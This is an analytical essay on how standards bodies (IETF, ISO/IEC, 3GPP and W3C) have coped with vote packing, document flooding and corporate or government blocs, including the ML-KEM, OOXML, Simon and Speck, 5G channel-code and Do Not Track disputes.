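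Other objections were answered, but the people who raised them rejected the answers. Lange argued that readers would take an RFC as the IETF's endorsement. In response, the chairs added the official meaning of the letter N, the registry's mark for ML-KEM alone. It means that the IETF has made no statement about whether the method is suitable. In June, before the chairs added this definition, Bernstein had questioned whether the registry would influence buyers, asking, "How many purchasing managers ever look at the IANA registry?" His worry is reasonable. The RFC will carry the standard statement that it represents the consensus of the IETF community, while the definition of N includes the words "no consensus exists". An engineer can reconcile the two, because the community may agree to describe a method without agreeing that it is a good idea, but a buyer may well read only the first.

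Opponents mainly objected that the group had no good reason to offer an option without the second layer of protection. Supporters answered that some customers want this option, that the code already exists, and that the IETF would recommend the hybrid, which has both layers, to everyone else. Under Resnick's test, this can count as an answer because a group may knowingly accept a risk.

Bernstein replied that the supporters could not agree on who would use it. In his June objection, he contrasted an assurance that only the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, would be affected with a statement that Chrome had already implemented the method. He also cited IETF rules requiring groups to resolve disagreements through open review and discussion, which a chair cannot do by asking people to stop talking. The chairs were entitled to refuse repetition, but a group can discuss a question many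 times without writing down its answer. After fifteen months, a short written answer from the chairs would have been more useful than another call for support.

Bernstein's estimate of the danger is less well supported. He predicted that software bugs would produce millions of breakable keys a year, but he calculated this for ML-DSA, a related method for digital signatures. He extended the conclusion to ML-KEM by arguing that it has less code but many more keys. Ivezic notes that no objector was claiming in July that ML-KEM itself was broken. The two sides mainly disagreed about how much protection to keep against a failure that nobody could yet demonstrate.

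The IETF's OpenPGP standard for encrypted email is more cautious, allowing this family of methods only in hybrids. This suggests that the opponents' request was reasonable, although email and web connections have different users and trade-offs.

### The NSA's part

Bernstein's most serious charge is that the NSA, which sets cryptographic rules for US military purchases, was "trying to buy IETF endorsement of weakened cryptography". He quotes an NSA employee who wrote that the agency was looking for products that support ML-KEM alone, and a participant who explained that Cisco would therefore implement ML-KEM alone. Someone also replied to the third last call openly from an NSA address.

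This shows that a large customer's preferences shaped the work. It doesn't show that the customer wanted a weaker product, and Bernstein cites official NSA guidance that may allow hybrids where a protocol standard requires them. His suspicion draws on the agency's history, including its part in the compromised Dual EC standard. Whatever the motive, the pressure came through purchasing, which a rule that protects chairs from a crowd of newcomers doesn't address.

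NIST has since weakened the commercial argument for using ML-KEM alone. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, sets out the final version of NIST's plan for replacing older methods. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the plan confirms that hybrids can be certified under FIPS 140, as US government buyers require. A supplier can therefore keep both layers and still sell to many of these buyers, though perhaps not to those bound by the NSA's rules. The plan also deprecates elliptic-curve methods after 2030, which gives supporters of ML-KEM alone a reason to prepare to do without them.

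### Result, delay and trust

On 30 July the IESG issued a *Last Call* (2026) to the whole IETF, inviting comments until 13 August on publishing the draft as an informational document, which is not on the IETF's standards track. Bernstein and Kobeissi were among those who responded. Connolly produced two more versions, and by October the draft was in the queue of the RFC Editor, which prepares documents for publication after the IESG approves them. The IETF had already published the hybrid as RFC 10024 in August.

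Volume probably did not change this result. Support stood at about three-quarters before the campaigns, and the method the group approved is still optional and carries no recommendation. The opponents improved the document considerably, but they did so through identifiable technical points, most of them raised by people who could explain them. The main reason for doubt is the February tally, because the draft might have failed if the chairs had counted votes then. It would still have passed if they had counted everyone in July.

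The dispute delayed the draft, with eight months between the end of the first last call and the request to publish on 28 July 2026. The group used some of that time well, on the warnings and the rule against reusing keys. A companion draft on ML-DSA signatures, from the same group and chairs, also faced opposition, with 14 objectors by Bernstein's count. The chairs declared consensus on that draft in April, and the IESG's *Document Action* (2026) approved it on 8 July, the day the third ML-KEM last call closed. The delay did not stop anyone from using ML-KEM alone, because the software was already available.

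The dispute's worst effect was on trust. Lange wrote two days before the third last call closed that nobody had addressed any of her concerns, and Bernstein has accused the chairs of inventing consensus. He appealed to both the IESG and the IAB, and the IAB denied his latest appeal on 30 June, while the last call was still running. Statements from other standards bodies suggest that the people who want to use the document are satisfied. Da Pieve's question is harder to dismiss as a losing side's complaint, because she asked only how the chairs had reached their decision.

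The chairs' way of weighing opinions will also disadvantage future participants. A newcomer with a sound objection to a TLS draft now knows that the chairs may give extra weight to established participants and recognised experts, but not how they decide who belongs in either group. Appelbaum's warning was heard under this system, but he was already well known in computer security. A stranger raising the same point would have had less reason to expect a hearing.

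## What happened when national votes were packed at ISO?

The TLS chairs could give less weight to newcomers because nobody in the IETF has a vote. ISO puts its later drafts to a ballot of countries, and no chair can discount a country's vote just because new members filled its committee a week earlier. In 2007 and 2008, such a ballot decided whether Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML (OOXML), would become an international standard.

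### Two layers of voting

A country's position usually starts in a national committee, where companies, public agencies and other organisations advise their national standards body how to vote. ISO and IEC expect each national body to take account of all relevant interests in its country, but let it decide who may join the committee, what membership costs and how the committee votes.

The national body then casts its vote in the international ballot. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favor and no more than one-quarter of all votes, including those from observers, are negative. Participating members are countries that have signed up to work actively in the international committee and must vote on all its drafts. Abstentions are excluded from both calculations.

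Someone who wants to win by numbers can therefore add companies to national committees or countries to the list of participating members. A country's size doesn't affect the weight of its vote, so in 2007 Jamaica's vote counted as much as Japan's.

### Six thousand pages in five months

OOXML describes the files that Microsoft Office produces. IBM and other competitors backed a rival format, OpenDocument, which was already an ISO standard. Microsoft gave its specification to Ecma International, an industry association, and a committee chaired by two Microsoft employees expanded it from about 2,000 pages to 6,000. In December 2006 Ecma submitted it to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology.

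Ecma used the fast track, which let an industry body put a finished standard directly to a ballot. Countries had one month for an initial review and five months to vote. An expert would have had to read about 40 pages a day, weekends included, to finish the draft in those five months.

### The Swedish committee

The Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) voted on 27 August 2007. Voting members cited in McNevin's *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* (2007) said that their number had grown from nine to 34 in two weeks, and that 23 of the new companies were certified Microsoft partners, all of which voted for OOXML. Of the original nine members, six voted against and three abstained. The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007) more cautiously reported more than 20 new companies, "many with strong links to Microsoft".

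If McNevin's figures are right, nobody who was on the committee before the surge voted yes. This is much clearer evidence of packing than anything in the TLS dispute, because anyone can remove the newcomers' votes and see the result change.

Microsoft gave its side in *Open XML*, a blog post by its standards director, Jason Matusow. An employee had emailed two partners, asking them to join at their own expense but also offering marketing activities and extra support. He withdrew the offer within hours, and Microsoft told SIS about it. According to BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007), another Microsoft manager said the offer had also included money. Both men said the email had not affected the vote. That is plausible, since two votes would hardly have mattered in a majority this large. But Microsoft's local staff had also openly encouraged other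 partners to join, and those partners did matter to the result.

Matusow defended this recruitment. He argued that SIS allowed late entry, that IBM had telephoned many of the same companies to ask for a no vote, and that Google had joined late too. In the United States, he wrote, Red Hat and many others had joined the national committee late just to vote no. He had a point, since companies that sell office software have a real interest in a document standard, and nine members were a small sample of Swedish industry. However, a company that joined two weeks before the vote would have had to read more than 400 pages a day to finish the draft. The newcomers on both sides mostly brought more interests into the committee and probably reviewed very little of the draft.

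SIS annulled the result on 30 August. Linux Pro Magazine's *Swedish OpenXML Vote Declared Invalid* reported that the official reason was that one participant had voted twice. The recruitment had broken no rule. The international ballot closed three days later, which left SIS no time for a second vote. The blog post *SIS declares voting invalid* (2007) called this the best outcome, because a second vote would have started a race between the two camps to register members. The annulment cancelled the packed vote but left Sweden with no position, when its original members would probably have produced a no. SIS later changed its rules so that members must take part in the work before they can vote.

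A rule against latecomers can help either side. In Germany, which voted yes, the committee reportedly refused votes to Deutsche Telekom and another opponent of OOXML because they had tried to join at the last minute. In the Netherlands, recruitment was unnecessary. The committee's chair complained that Microsoft alone had blocked an almost unanimous decision to approve the draft with conditions, and the country abstained.

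### Thirteen new members or five converts

The draft failed both tests in the first international ballot. ISO's announcement, preserved in Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007), reports 53% approval among participating members and 26% negative votes overall. The counts were 17 approvals out of 32 and 18 negative votes out of 69. A yes vote from Sweden would not have changed the result. The negative share would have fallen to 25.7%, still above the limit, and approval would have reached only 54.5% even if Sweden had counted as a participating member.

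With 17 approvals from 32 participating members, a sponsor would have needed 13 new countries to join and approve the draft to reach two-thirds. If y of n members approve, and k new members join and also approve, the draft reaches two-thirds when (y + k) / (n + k) ≥ 2/3, which simplifies to k ≥ 2n − 3y. Here, k must be at least 64 − 51 = 13, which would bring the total to 30 out of 45, exactly two-thirds.

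A country that switches from no to yes adds an approval without adding to the total votes, so the sponsor needs only a third as many switches as new approvals, rounded up to five. If opponents abstain instead, the sponsor needs seven of them. The second test was easier to meet, because three more approvals from any countries would have brought the negative share down to exactly 25%.

Some countries became participating members shortly before the first ballot. Soon after it, Leenaars wondered in *ooXML*, a message to other Internet Society chapters, how many more would join before the next stage in February. ISO gave the number of participating members as 41 both at the time of the message and when it announced the final result, so there is no sign of another rush to join.

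Adding votes within national committees was probably cheaper than adding participating members at ISO. Joining the Swedish committee reportedly cost about $2,500, so 23 companies would have paid less than $60,000 in total. At that price, a sponsor could pack five national committees for under $300,000, if their rules let newcomers vote at once. Adding thirteen participating members means persuading thirteen national bodies to accept a continuing duty to vote. This may be easier in a country with no active committee, where a sponsor might need to convince only one official.

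### A thousand responses in five days

The fast track gave the draft a second chance, because countries would discuss their comments at a resolution meeting and then have 30 days to change their votes. *OOXML*, an article by the European digital rights group EDRi, reported that the standards bodies of New Zealand and France had suggested another option. ISO and IEC could publish the specification as a technical report, which has less standing than a standard, and give countries more time to work on it.

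The first ballot had produced 3,500 comments, or 1,027 after duplicates were removed. Ecma answered them in a 1,600-page document that proposed 873 changes to the draft. Countries had six weeks to study it. The meeting took place in Geneva from 25 to 29 February 2008. If the delegates worked eight hours a day, they had a little over two minutes for each response.

Participants discussed only about a fifth of the changes. Countries voted on the rest by marking a form to approve, reject or abstain on each one. ISO (2008) noted that participants had agreed to this system and had discussed the issues countries had made a priority, such as accessibility and date formats.

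Ecma's willingness to change so much suggests that many of the comments identified real faults. But there were so many comments that the delegates could not examine most of the answers, which hurt the people who had commented. The duplicates may have come from shared templates, although several experts could easily have found the same mistake in such a long draft. The sponsor also bears a lot of responsibility, since most national committees cannot review a 6,000-page document. An IETF group could have kept working on its mailing list for another year, but the fast track had only one meeting.

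### Did packing decide the result?

By the end of March, enough countries had changed their votes. ISO announced 75% approval among participating members and 14% negative votes overall. If 32 participating members voted again, 24 approved, seven more than in September.

Norway was one of the countries that switched. Its committee had grown from six or seven members to 30 during the dispute, and most of them still wanted to vote no. The staff of the Norwegian standards body voted yes anyway, which shows that a sponsor doesn't need a majority in a committee if officials above it can overrule the members. In October 2008, 13 of the 23 people then on the committee resigned, 12 of them with ties to the open-source movement.

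The evidence that packing changed the international result is weaker than the evidence from Sweden, which had no vote in the end. One rough check is to leave out the countries that seemed to have reviewed the draft least. In September, eight participating members had approved all 6,000 pages without comment. If those eight approved again in March, removing them leaves 16 approvals out of 24, exactly the two-thirds needed to pass. Approving without comment doesn't prove outside pressure, because small national bodies often lack the experts to assess a draft and approve it by default. And since Ecma had accepted hundreds of corrections, some countries had good reasons to change their votes.

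Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. According to ISO, an appeal needed the support of two-thirds of the members of the two organisations' technical boards to proceed, and none of the four received it. ISO's secretary-general had argued that the process followed the rules and that national bodies had voted under their own responsibility. This was a reasonable defence of ISO's conduct, but it meant that nobody at the international level would examine how a country had arrived at its vote. In Britain, a Unix user group tried to challenge the national decision in court, and the judge found no arguable breach of procedure.

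ISO and IEC published the standard in November 2008, less than two years after Ecma had submitted it, but the process damaged trust in them. IBM and Red Hat said that ISO was losing credibility. Representatives of government open-source programmes in six countries, including three of the four that had appealed, said they would no longer treat ISO standards as automatically valid for government use.

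### What ISO and IEC changed

Germany's standards body, which had voted yes both times, found no serious breach of the rules but still wanted ISO and IEC to amend the fast track. A JTC 1 group met in late 2008 and recommended principles for future resolution meetings. The principles kept the most criticised feature of the Geneva meeting, a single session to deal with all the comments. Andy Updegrove, a lawyer whose firm represented the consortium behind OpenDocument, complained that the group had basically ratified what happened in Geneva.

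A much larger change took effect this October, when an "adoption process" replaced the fast track. ISO presented it as a clearer and more consistent procedure and did not mention OOXML. Under the new rules, two-thirds of the participating members voting must first agree to consider an outside document. The submitter must also confirm that the document does not conflict with existing international standards, a claim OpenDocument's supporters would have disputed in 2007. If the document then fails the main ballot, or passes but needs immediate changes, the adoption process ends. The document can continue only through ordinary development in a working group, and only if the submitter chose that option at the start. Under these rules, OOXML's fast track would have ended in September 2007, without the Geneva meeting or the second count.

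The new rules do less about packing. A country can still become a participating member at any time, unless it lost that status through inactivity, in which case it must wait 12 months to return. ISO/IEC exclude negative votes without technical comments but count approvals without them, so a sponsor's recruits have less work to do than an opponent's. The main ballot lasts 12 weeks, so reviewers would have to read 71 pages a day to finish a draft as long as OOXML. National committees keep their own membership rules, and only some of these are balance rules, which limit the share of votes that one category of interest may hold. All of this also applies to JTC 1's committee for AI standards.

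### How experts blocked two NSA ciphers

In autumn 2014 the US national body proposed adding two ciphers, Simon and Speck, to an ISO/IEC standard for encryption on devices with little computing power. The NSA had designed both, and two of its employees became the project's editors. The Dual EC scandal was still recent, and many experts from other countries wanted to know how the designers had judged the ciphers to be secure.

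Three ballots followed between late 2016 and early 2018. The last column of the table applies the formula from the OOXML case.

| Ballot | In favour | Against | Approval | New approving members needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOXML, September 2007 (participating members) | 17 | 15 | 53.1% | 13 |
| Simon and Speck, first draft | 15 | 8 | 65.2% | 1 |
| Simon and Speck, second draft | 15 | 7 | 68.2% | 0 |
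| Simon and Speck, third draft | 14 | 8 | 63.6% | 2 |

Another 26 countries abstained in the first of these ballots, and the NSA needed the support of only one of them. The second draft reached two-thirds by a single vote. A sceptical ESMT blog post from that time, *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards*, predicted that the agency would win. But at a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four wanted another draft and four abstained. The parent committee confirmed the cancellation.

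The opponents had hardly any margin in these ballots, so something else must have helped them. The most important factor was probably the stage of the process. Simon and Speck were still committee drafts, which require consensus under ISO and IEC rules, with a two-thirds vote used only when consensus is in doubt. After the second ballot, the experts could argue that sustained opposition on substantial issues remained, and they obtained a third draft before the project could move forward. OOXML had gone straight to the later kind of ballot, where only the votes count under the current rules, even if such opposition remains.

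The opponents also had a few precise questions that they could repeat at each meeting. One concerned rounds, the repeated steps in which a cipher scrambles data. More rounds make a cipher slower but harder to break. The designers wrote that attackers were still about 30% short of breaking the full number of rounds. Experts who worked through the designers' own figures found a smaller margin for nearly every version, and no more than about 18% for any version of Speck. The editors refused to explain further. A committee can track one unanswered question over several meetings much more easily than it can check a thousand answers in a week.

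This history comes largely from participants who opposed the ciphers. NSA says it knows of no technique that would let anyone exploit them. The working group's members lacked enough information to agree, and the group stressed that its decision was not a judgment of the ciphers' security.

Microsoft had business partners in many countries who stood to gain from OOXML. The NSA had no comparable network, several allied governments distrusted it, and there is no sign that it tried to recruit new members. The NSA case shows that experts can hold out against a powerful sponsor when the rules require the sponsor to answer them. It is weak evidence that they could have held out against packing, because one or two more friendly countries would have given the NSA a two-thirds majority in the ballots it lost.

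The victory was also only partial. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that ISO published both ciphers in separate standards for radio identification tags in November 2018, seven months after the Wuhan meeting.

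## How does 3GPP cope with thousands of company proposals?

3GPP is a good example of a standards body that keeps working while nearly flooded with documents, even without an organised campaign to overload it. At an ordinary meeting, companies submit more documents than the delegates could discuss in a month, and the largest companies hold a dozen or more memberships each. 3GPP still produces standards, and phones from rival manufacturers still work on the same networks.

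### How a proposal becomes part of a standard

A company that wants to change how phones connect sends delegates to a working group, such as RAN1, which handles the physical radio signal, or RAN2, which handles the radio protocols. The delegates submit numbered contributions, such as R1-2506715, a RAN1 document from 2025. The group may agree to a contribution, ask for a revision, or "note" it, which usually means the group takes no further action. A plenary group approves the finished specification, and anyone who wants to change it later must submit a formal change request.

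The procedures that 3GPP (2026) brought into force in January define consensus almost as ISO does, so a determined opponent has more power at 3GPP than at the IETF. At a face-to-face meeting, however, only delegates in the room may object, not those following online.

If a small minority keeps objecting, the chair can declare a "working agreement" and the group carries on with the majority's approach. Any member may challenge the agreement and force a vote, usually at the next meeting. The agreement stands if it gets the usual 71% of the vote. Otherwise, the group must undo every change it made under it.

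Votes are rare in 3GPP. Its *Elections and Technical Votes* page lists 17 non-election ballots between March 2021 and May 2025, none of them in a radio group. An earlier version of the page marks some of the 17 as cancelled and shows that the radio plenary voted on a working agreement in 2019.

### Twelve hundred documents in a week

The document numbers 3GPP assigned for RAN1's October 2025 meeting span about 1,200 contributions. If delegates had worked eight hours a day for five days, they would have had two minutes for each. At least a dozen companies wrote papers about a single letter from RAN2, according to 3GPP notes from the meeting. 6GWorld's *6G in Dalian*, a delegate's account of this year's meetings in China, mentions thousands of documents that ended as "Noted" and "twenty companies bringing the same idea in slightly different packaging".

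A few companies write most of the contributions to 3GPP. *Understanding the Difference Between Participants and Contributors in a Standard-Development Process* (Casaccia, Petrovčič and Vuong, 2024) counted almost a million contributions since work on 5G began. Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and ZTE wrote 54% of them. No other company wrote more than 3%, and over 300 members wrote none. Some of these members may lack the staff to contribute, but others probably joined only to follow the work.

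These totals vary widely by source. An analyst's column in RCR Wireless puts contributions on 5G devices at nearly 300,000, about 80% of all contributions, which implies a total of around 375,000. The two counts must include different kinds of document.

### Why companies write so many

A patent is essential to a standard if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention. The patent's owner can seek royalties on every phone that connects to the network, so a company has a strong reason to get its own patented method into the standard.

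Kang and Bekkers (2015) examined whether companies time their patents to the meetings. They studied the first 77 meetings on the main 3G and 4G radio standards, held over more than 12 years, and collected over 14,000 patents from all 939 attendees and from people who did not attend. Companies filed far more of the patents they later claimed as essential just before or during meetings than at other times, and the patents filed around meetings had less technical merit. Many companies then sent the inventors to the meeting to negotiate the technology into the standard.

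Careful companies have a legitimate reason to file just before meetings, since they can lose the right to patent an idea if they present it in public first. The lower merit of these patents is harder to explain this way, because if the meetings had only set a deadline for good inventions, the patents filed just before them should have been about as valuable as the rest.

Companies can also fit a patent to a standard after the group has finished, which a limit on contributions would not prevent. US law lets an applicant file a "continuation", which adds new claims to an older application and keeps its original date. *Patenting Inventions or Inventing Patents?* (Righi and Simcoe, 2020) found that companies filed more than half of the essential patents in its data after the standard was published.

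Patents probably explain only part of the volume, though. RAN1 and RAN2 account for 93% of the patents that companies have declared essential to 5G, according to Casaccia and colleagues. WhatTheSpec's *The group and its six rooms*, which draws on an independent database of 3GPP documents, attributes about 353,000 of 1.63 million meeting documents (22%) to these two groups. The comparison is rough because the database includes earlier generations, but most documents come from groups with few essential patents.

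Companies also submit proposals to build their reputations. MacTech (2020) reported a ranking by the research firm Strategy Analytics that placed Huawei first in 5G standards, ahead of Ericsson, Nokia, Qualcomm and China Mobile. The ranking also considered who chaired groups and led work items. Some observers suspect that employers pay bonuses for each contribution, but there is little public evidence of how common this is.

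Casaccia and two colleagues object to such rankings because one contribution may correct the wording of a sentence while another may take months of simulation. Their argument is sound, even though all three worked for Qualcomm, which earns large sums from patents and would look better in a ranking that counted inventions.

### What the defences cost small companies

The chair must send a draft agenda at least 21 days before a meeting, with a deadline for documents. Late contributions are left to informal guidelines, and the 3GPP notes for RAN1's February 2026 meeting include a reminder to submit on time. A large company can prepare thirty papers in parallel for the same deadline, while an engineer working alone has to skip some topics.

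Some groups also cap the number of documents each company can submit, as RAN2's agendas do for many topics. This is probably the fairest of the defences, because a small company rarely has enough to say to reach the cap. But companies can get around it by persuading partners to submit related papers, which is easier for those with many partners.

The most useful defence is the moderator. For the letter from RAN2, RAN1 appointed a delegate from LG Electronics to handle the replies. A moderator reads the papers on a topic, groups similar proposals and drafts text that the meeting can accept or amend, so the delegates argue about one summary instead of twelve papers. This also helps a small company, which has much less to read. However, the summary may omit its proposal, and the company needs somebody in the room to notice. Moderators also usually work for companies with a stake in the topic.

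Groups move part of the argument into written rounds, by email or in an online tool, where companies answer a set of questions and comment on each other's answers. These rounds save travel and leave a record of who objected and why. But a group may run many at once. A company with one delegate cannot keep up with twenty discussions, and the others may take its silence for agreement.

Finally, 3GPP limits the work it takes on. A new work item needs the support of at least four members, who should then contribute to it. A start-up has to find three other members, while Nokia could, as the rule is worded, supply four affiliates, because the procedures use corporate groups only to determine voting rights. Even then, the plenary can refuse to approve the item.

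A presentation reposted by Manuals.plus (2025) sets stricter limits on further 5G studies and quotes a principle of "lean and streamlined standards for 6G", under which the groups should avoid adopting several options for the same function. Twenty-one companies endorsed the principle, including Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm, which suggests that even the most prolific contributors find the volume a burden. The plenary for services and system architecture still approved 30 new work and study items in June 2026 alone, according to WhatTheSpec's *What a plenary is*. If the limits become tight, they will favour companies that already have a place on the agenda.

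### One company with fourteen votes

A multinational can join 3GPP through several of 3GPP's regional partners, and its subsidiaries can join separately, so one company can hold several votes. The voting list that 3GPP (2021) published for RAN3, the group for network interfaces, contains 152 voting members. Counted by company name, Nokia had 14 votes, Ericsson 13, Qualcomm 11 and Samsung 10. Huawei and its chip company HiSilicon together had 13, or 15 if its American research company Futurewei is also included.

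If all 152 members vote, a proposal needs 108 votes to reach 71%, so 45 votes can block it. No company could block a proposal alone. Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei together would fall just short, but they would have enough votes if Qualcomm joined them.

Keeping these votes takes fewer people than the list suggests. Hayes explains in *Procedures for the New Age* that a member earns its vote by showing commitment to the group, originally by sending a delegate to face-to-face meetings. When the pandemic moved meetings online, one company argued in a 3GPP discussion that online attendance was "substantially inferior" proof of commitment. Yet a member loses its vote only if it misses three face-to-face meetings in a row, so affiliates can take turns attending. No more than eight of Nokia's 14 voting companies attended any of the six meetings on the RAN3 list. Each voter may also carry proxies for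 five others at a face-to-face meeting, so three delegates could cast all 14 votes.

3GPP has since capped each corporate group at 16 votes in total and eight through any one regional partner. The voting software has applied both caps since February 2024. If we again count by company name, they would have removed only one vote from the 2021 list, because Nokia had nine voters through ETSI, the European partner. The caps mainly stop companies from adding more affiliates. They are milder than the EU's rule, which excludes company votes from some decisions on European standards.

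These numbers matter even when nobody calls a vote. Delegates can work out in advance who would win, and a small company that expects to lose has little reason to hold out.

### The contest over 5G channel codes

The best-known contest between company blocs in 3GPP took place in 2016, over the channel code for 5G. A channel code specifies the redundant bits that a transmitter adds to a message so that the receiver can repair bits corrupted by the radio link. RAN1 had three main candidates: turbo codes, which 3G and 4G phones already used; LDPC codes, common in Wi-Fi; and polar codes, which the engineer Erdal Arıkan had introduced only a few years earlier. Qualcomm and Samsung were among the leading supporters of LDPC, and Huawei led the support for polar codes.

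Both camps submitted simulations and joint proposals with long lists of co-signing companies. Such a list is an informal count of votes, and affiliates or business partners can lengthen it without adding an argument. But the chair can also see from it whether an option has any chance of consensus, and by 2016 no single code had enough support to be adopted for every use.

RAN1 settled the matter in two steps. In Lisbon in October, it chose LDPC for long blocks of user data. In Reno a month later, it extended LDPC to short blocks of user data and chose polar codes for control messages, which tell a phone when and how to transmit.

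Bargaining surely played a part in the result, which gave each bloc a share, but the split also had a good technical basis. LDPC decoders can process many bits in parallel, which suits very fast downloads, while polar codes perform well on short control messages. 4G had also already used different codes for data and control. The outcome is therefore weak evidence that the blocs' numbers outweighed technical merit. The split required every 5G phone to support two families of codes, and it gave patent owners in both camps something to license.

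The contest damaged trust much later, and mostly outside 3GPP. In 2018, Chinese social media users accused Lenovo of betraying Huawei by supporting LDPC in the first round. Lenovo replied that it had supported polar codes in the second, and Huawei publicly thanked it. Companies that expect this kind of criticism at home will find it harder to change sides on technical grounds.

### Do Chinese companies flood 3GPP?

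Critics have accused Chinese companies, particularly Huawei, of flooding 3GPP with weak contributions. Huawei does submit the most. If it were padding its total, the groups should reject an unusually large share of its documents. ABI Research's *Top Three 5G 3GPP Contributors* (2024) gives both figures for 2016 to June 2024. The last column shows their product.

| Company | Contributions | Share approved | Approved, approximately |
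|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 95,411 | 39% | 37,200 |
| Ericsson | 78,046 | 37% | 28,900 |
| Nokia | 54,892 | 37% | 20,300 |

Huawei has the highest approval rate of any contributor, by a small margin. It submitted about 17,000 more documents than Ericsson over eight and a half years. That difference is between 2% and 5% of all contributions, depending on the source for the total, so the groups would have been almost as busy if Huawei had submitted only as many as Ericsson. If Huawei's volume counts as flooding 3GPP, then its European rivals' volume does too.

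However, approval is a poor measure of quality. A company can raise its rate with small corrections that nobody opposes, and a rejected proposal may have started a useful discussion. The rate also changes with the definition. SESEC, a European project that monitors standardisation in China, credited Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm with more than 10,000 5G submissions by October 2021, of which the groups had approved more than 2,000, or roughly a fifth. That is about half of ABI's rate. These figures are evidence against the charge that Huawei's contributions are mostly padding, but they cannot establish that they are better than anyone else's.

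Votes and leadership posts deserve closer attention. Companies headquartered in China held roughly 45 of the 152 votes on the RAN3 list, about enough to block a proposal if they all voted together. The dispute over Lenovo suggests that they don't automatically vote together but face pressure to do so. SESEC reports that China's share of chair and vice-chair posts rose from 19% in 2017 to 36% in 2021. Part of this increase may reflect how much work Chinese companies do, and Samsung, a Korean company, held more posts than Huawei.

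ATIS, the US partner organisation, raised the issue of balance at the meeting that took up the voting caps, in a paper that WhatTheSpec lists as "Reminder on the Need for Balance in TSGs and WGs". 3GPP introduced rules on the balance of leaders in 2025. A working group may have up to three leaders, of whom no more than two may come from companies headquartered in the same regional partner's area, and it may have two such leaders for no more than four years in a row. Neither limit applies if no other candidate stands. Chairing a group takes much of an engineer's time, so most alternative candidates will have to come from other large companies.

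## How did the W3C handle organised blocs over tracking and copy protection?

The company blocs in 3GPP wanted different codes for 5G, but all of them wanted a 5G standard. In two long disputes at the W3C, many participants preferred no standard to the one on offer. One dispute was over Do Not Track, a browser signal for asking websites not to track the user, and the other was over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which let browsers play copy-protected video.

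### How the W3C treats dissent

The W3C's written rules make consensus harder to reach than the IETF's do. The 2023 Process Document defines consensus as substantial support with no sustained objection from anybody in the group. A group should prefer the proposal that provokes the weakest objections, even over one that a large majority supports but a few people strongly oppose. However, a chair who thinks the group has duly considered the dissenters' concerns may record a decision without consensus and move on.

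Dissenters can then file a Formal Objection. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and the W3C's Director, used to rule on objections that nobody could settle, and a Council now does this. Member organisations can also appeal some decisions. Each has one representative on the Advisory Committee, and if 5% of these representatives support an appeal, the whole committee votes. Under the 2023 rules, the decision is overturned if more members reject it than approve it.

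### Two years without a definition of tracking

Browsers could easily send a Do Not Track signal, but deciding how websites should respond to it was hard. The working group first met in September 2011, and the W3C gave it until July 2012 to write two documents, one on the signal and one on compliance.

The group could not agree on what tracking was. According to *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014), one side thought it wrong merely to collect people's browsing data, and the other considered using the data a business necessity. Participants at a preparatory workshop had hummed to choose among three definitions and split about evenly. One participant later complained about using hums to settle a question worth billions of dollars.

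Without a definition, the group argued over each exception separately. Advertisers said they needed detailed records of the pages people visited so they could detect fraud, prove that ads had run and satisfy auditors. For auditing, they said they needed the records for up to seven years. According to W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), the group invited two accountants from Deloitte & Touche to explain the auditing rules but still reached no agreement.

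By March 2014 the group had 99 participants from 42 organisations, plus seven invited experts. It had held 105 conference calls, typically 90 minutes long, or almost four working weeks in total. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student and privacy advocate, counted 7,148 emails by June 2013, about ten a day. In his resignation letter the next month, he wrote that the deadline for last call had moved four times, from January 2012 to July 2013, and that at least 23 contested issues were still open.

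### Did advertisers pack the group?

The group grew through the autumn of 2012, partly because more advertising companies and associations joined. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) took part, as did four of its member associations and several of those associations' member companies. The rule on related members does little about this overlap because it covers ownership and contracts but not shared membership of a trade association.

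Mayer told Tene and Hughes that advertisers had tried to pack the group, mainly to make it very hard to reach any agreement they disliked. Another privacy advocate, Alexander Hanff, argued that companies could keep tracking people for as long as the talks lasted, so their best strategy was to stall. Mayer and Hanff had both lost many arguments with the advertisers. The newcomers also had an obvious reason to join, because the standard threatened their income. Industry was divided too, and some participants worried more about competitors than about privacy advocates.

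But joining cost a large company more than $68,000. Advertisers could afford many more seats than their opponents, who mostly relied on invitations to avoid the fee and often worked unpaid.

Blocking an agreement takes far fewer people than winning a vote. By Mayer's account, the early chairs wanted at least three camps to agree: the companies that tracked users, the browser makers and the people who spoke for users. This gave each camp a veto that the W3C's rules did not require. The advertisers would have had a veto with five members or fifty, and the extra members mostly added objections for the group to work through.

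The group also had trouble with its own supporters. In May 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would switch the signal on by default. In June the group agreed that browsers should not do this, but participants then argued about whether websites could ignore a browser that did. Tene and Hughes suspect that Microsoft's decision may have doomed a process that had already stalled.

### Forty pages of reasons

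In July 2013 the group's two chairs, Matthias Schunter and the law professor Peter Swire, had to choose a text for the group to work from. According to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), the DAA's proposal would have limited how long companies could keep the addresses of pages a person had visited. Companies could still have collected and used general information about the person's interests, such as "interested in travel". The chairs rejected the proposal in favour of a stricter draft from June.

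The chairs' choice of the June draft is good evidence that advertisers did not control them through numbers. Mayer's letter quotes eleven comments against the draft, nine from advertising associations or Yahoo and two from consumer groups. He chose the sample himself, but it suggests that most of the organised industry opposed the draft.

Unlike the TLS chairs at the IETF, they also explained themselves, in about 40 single-spaced pages that cited participants' comments. The explanation satisfied neither side. Mayer resigned two weeks later, complaining that the group had no clear rules for making decisions. Swire left in August to join a presidential review of US intelligence. On 17 September the DAA withdrew, and in its letter Mastria (2013) accused Swire of rejecting the DAA's views "out of hand".

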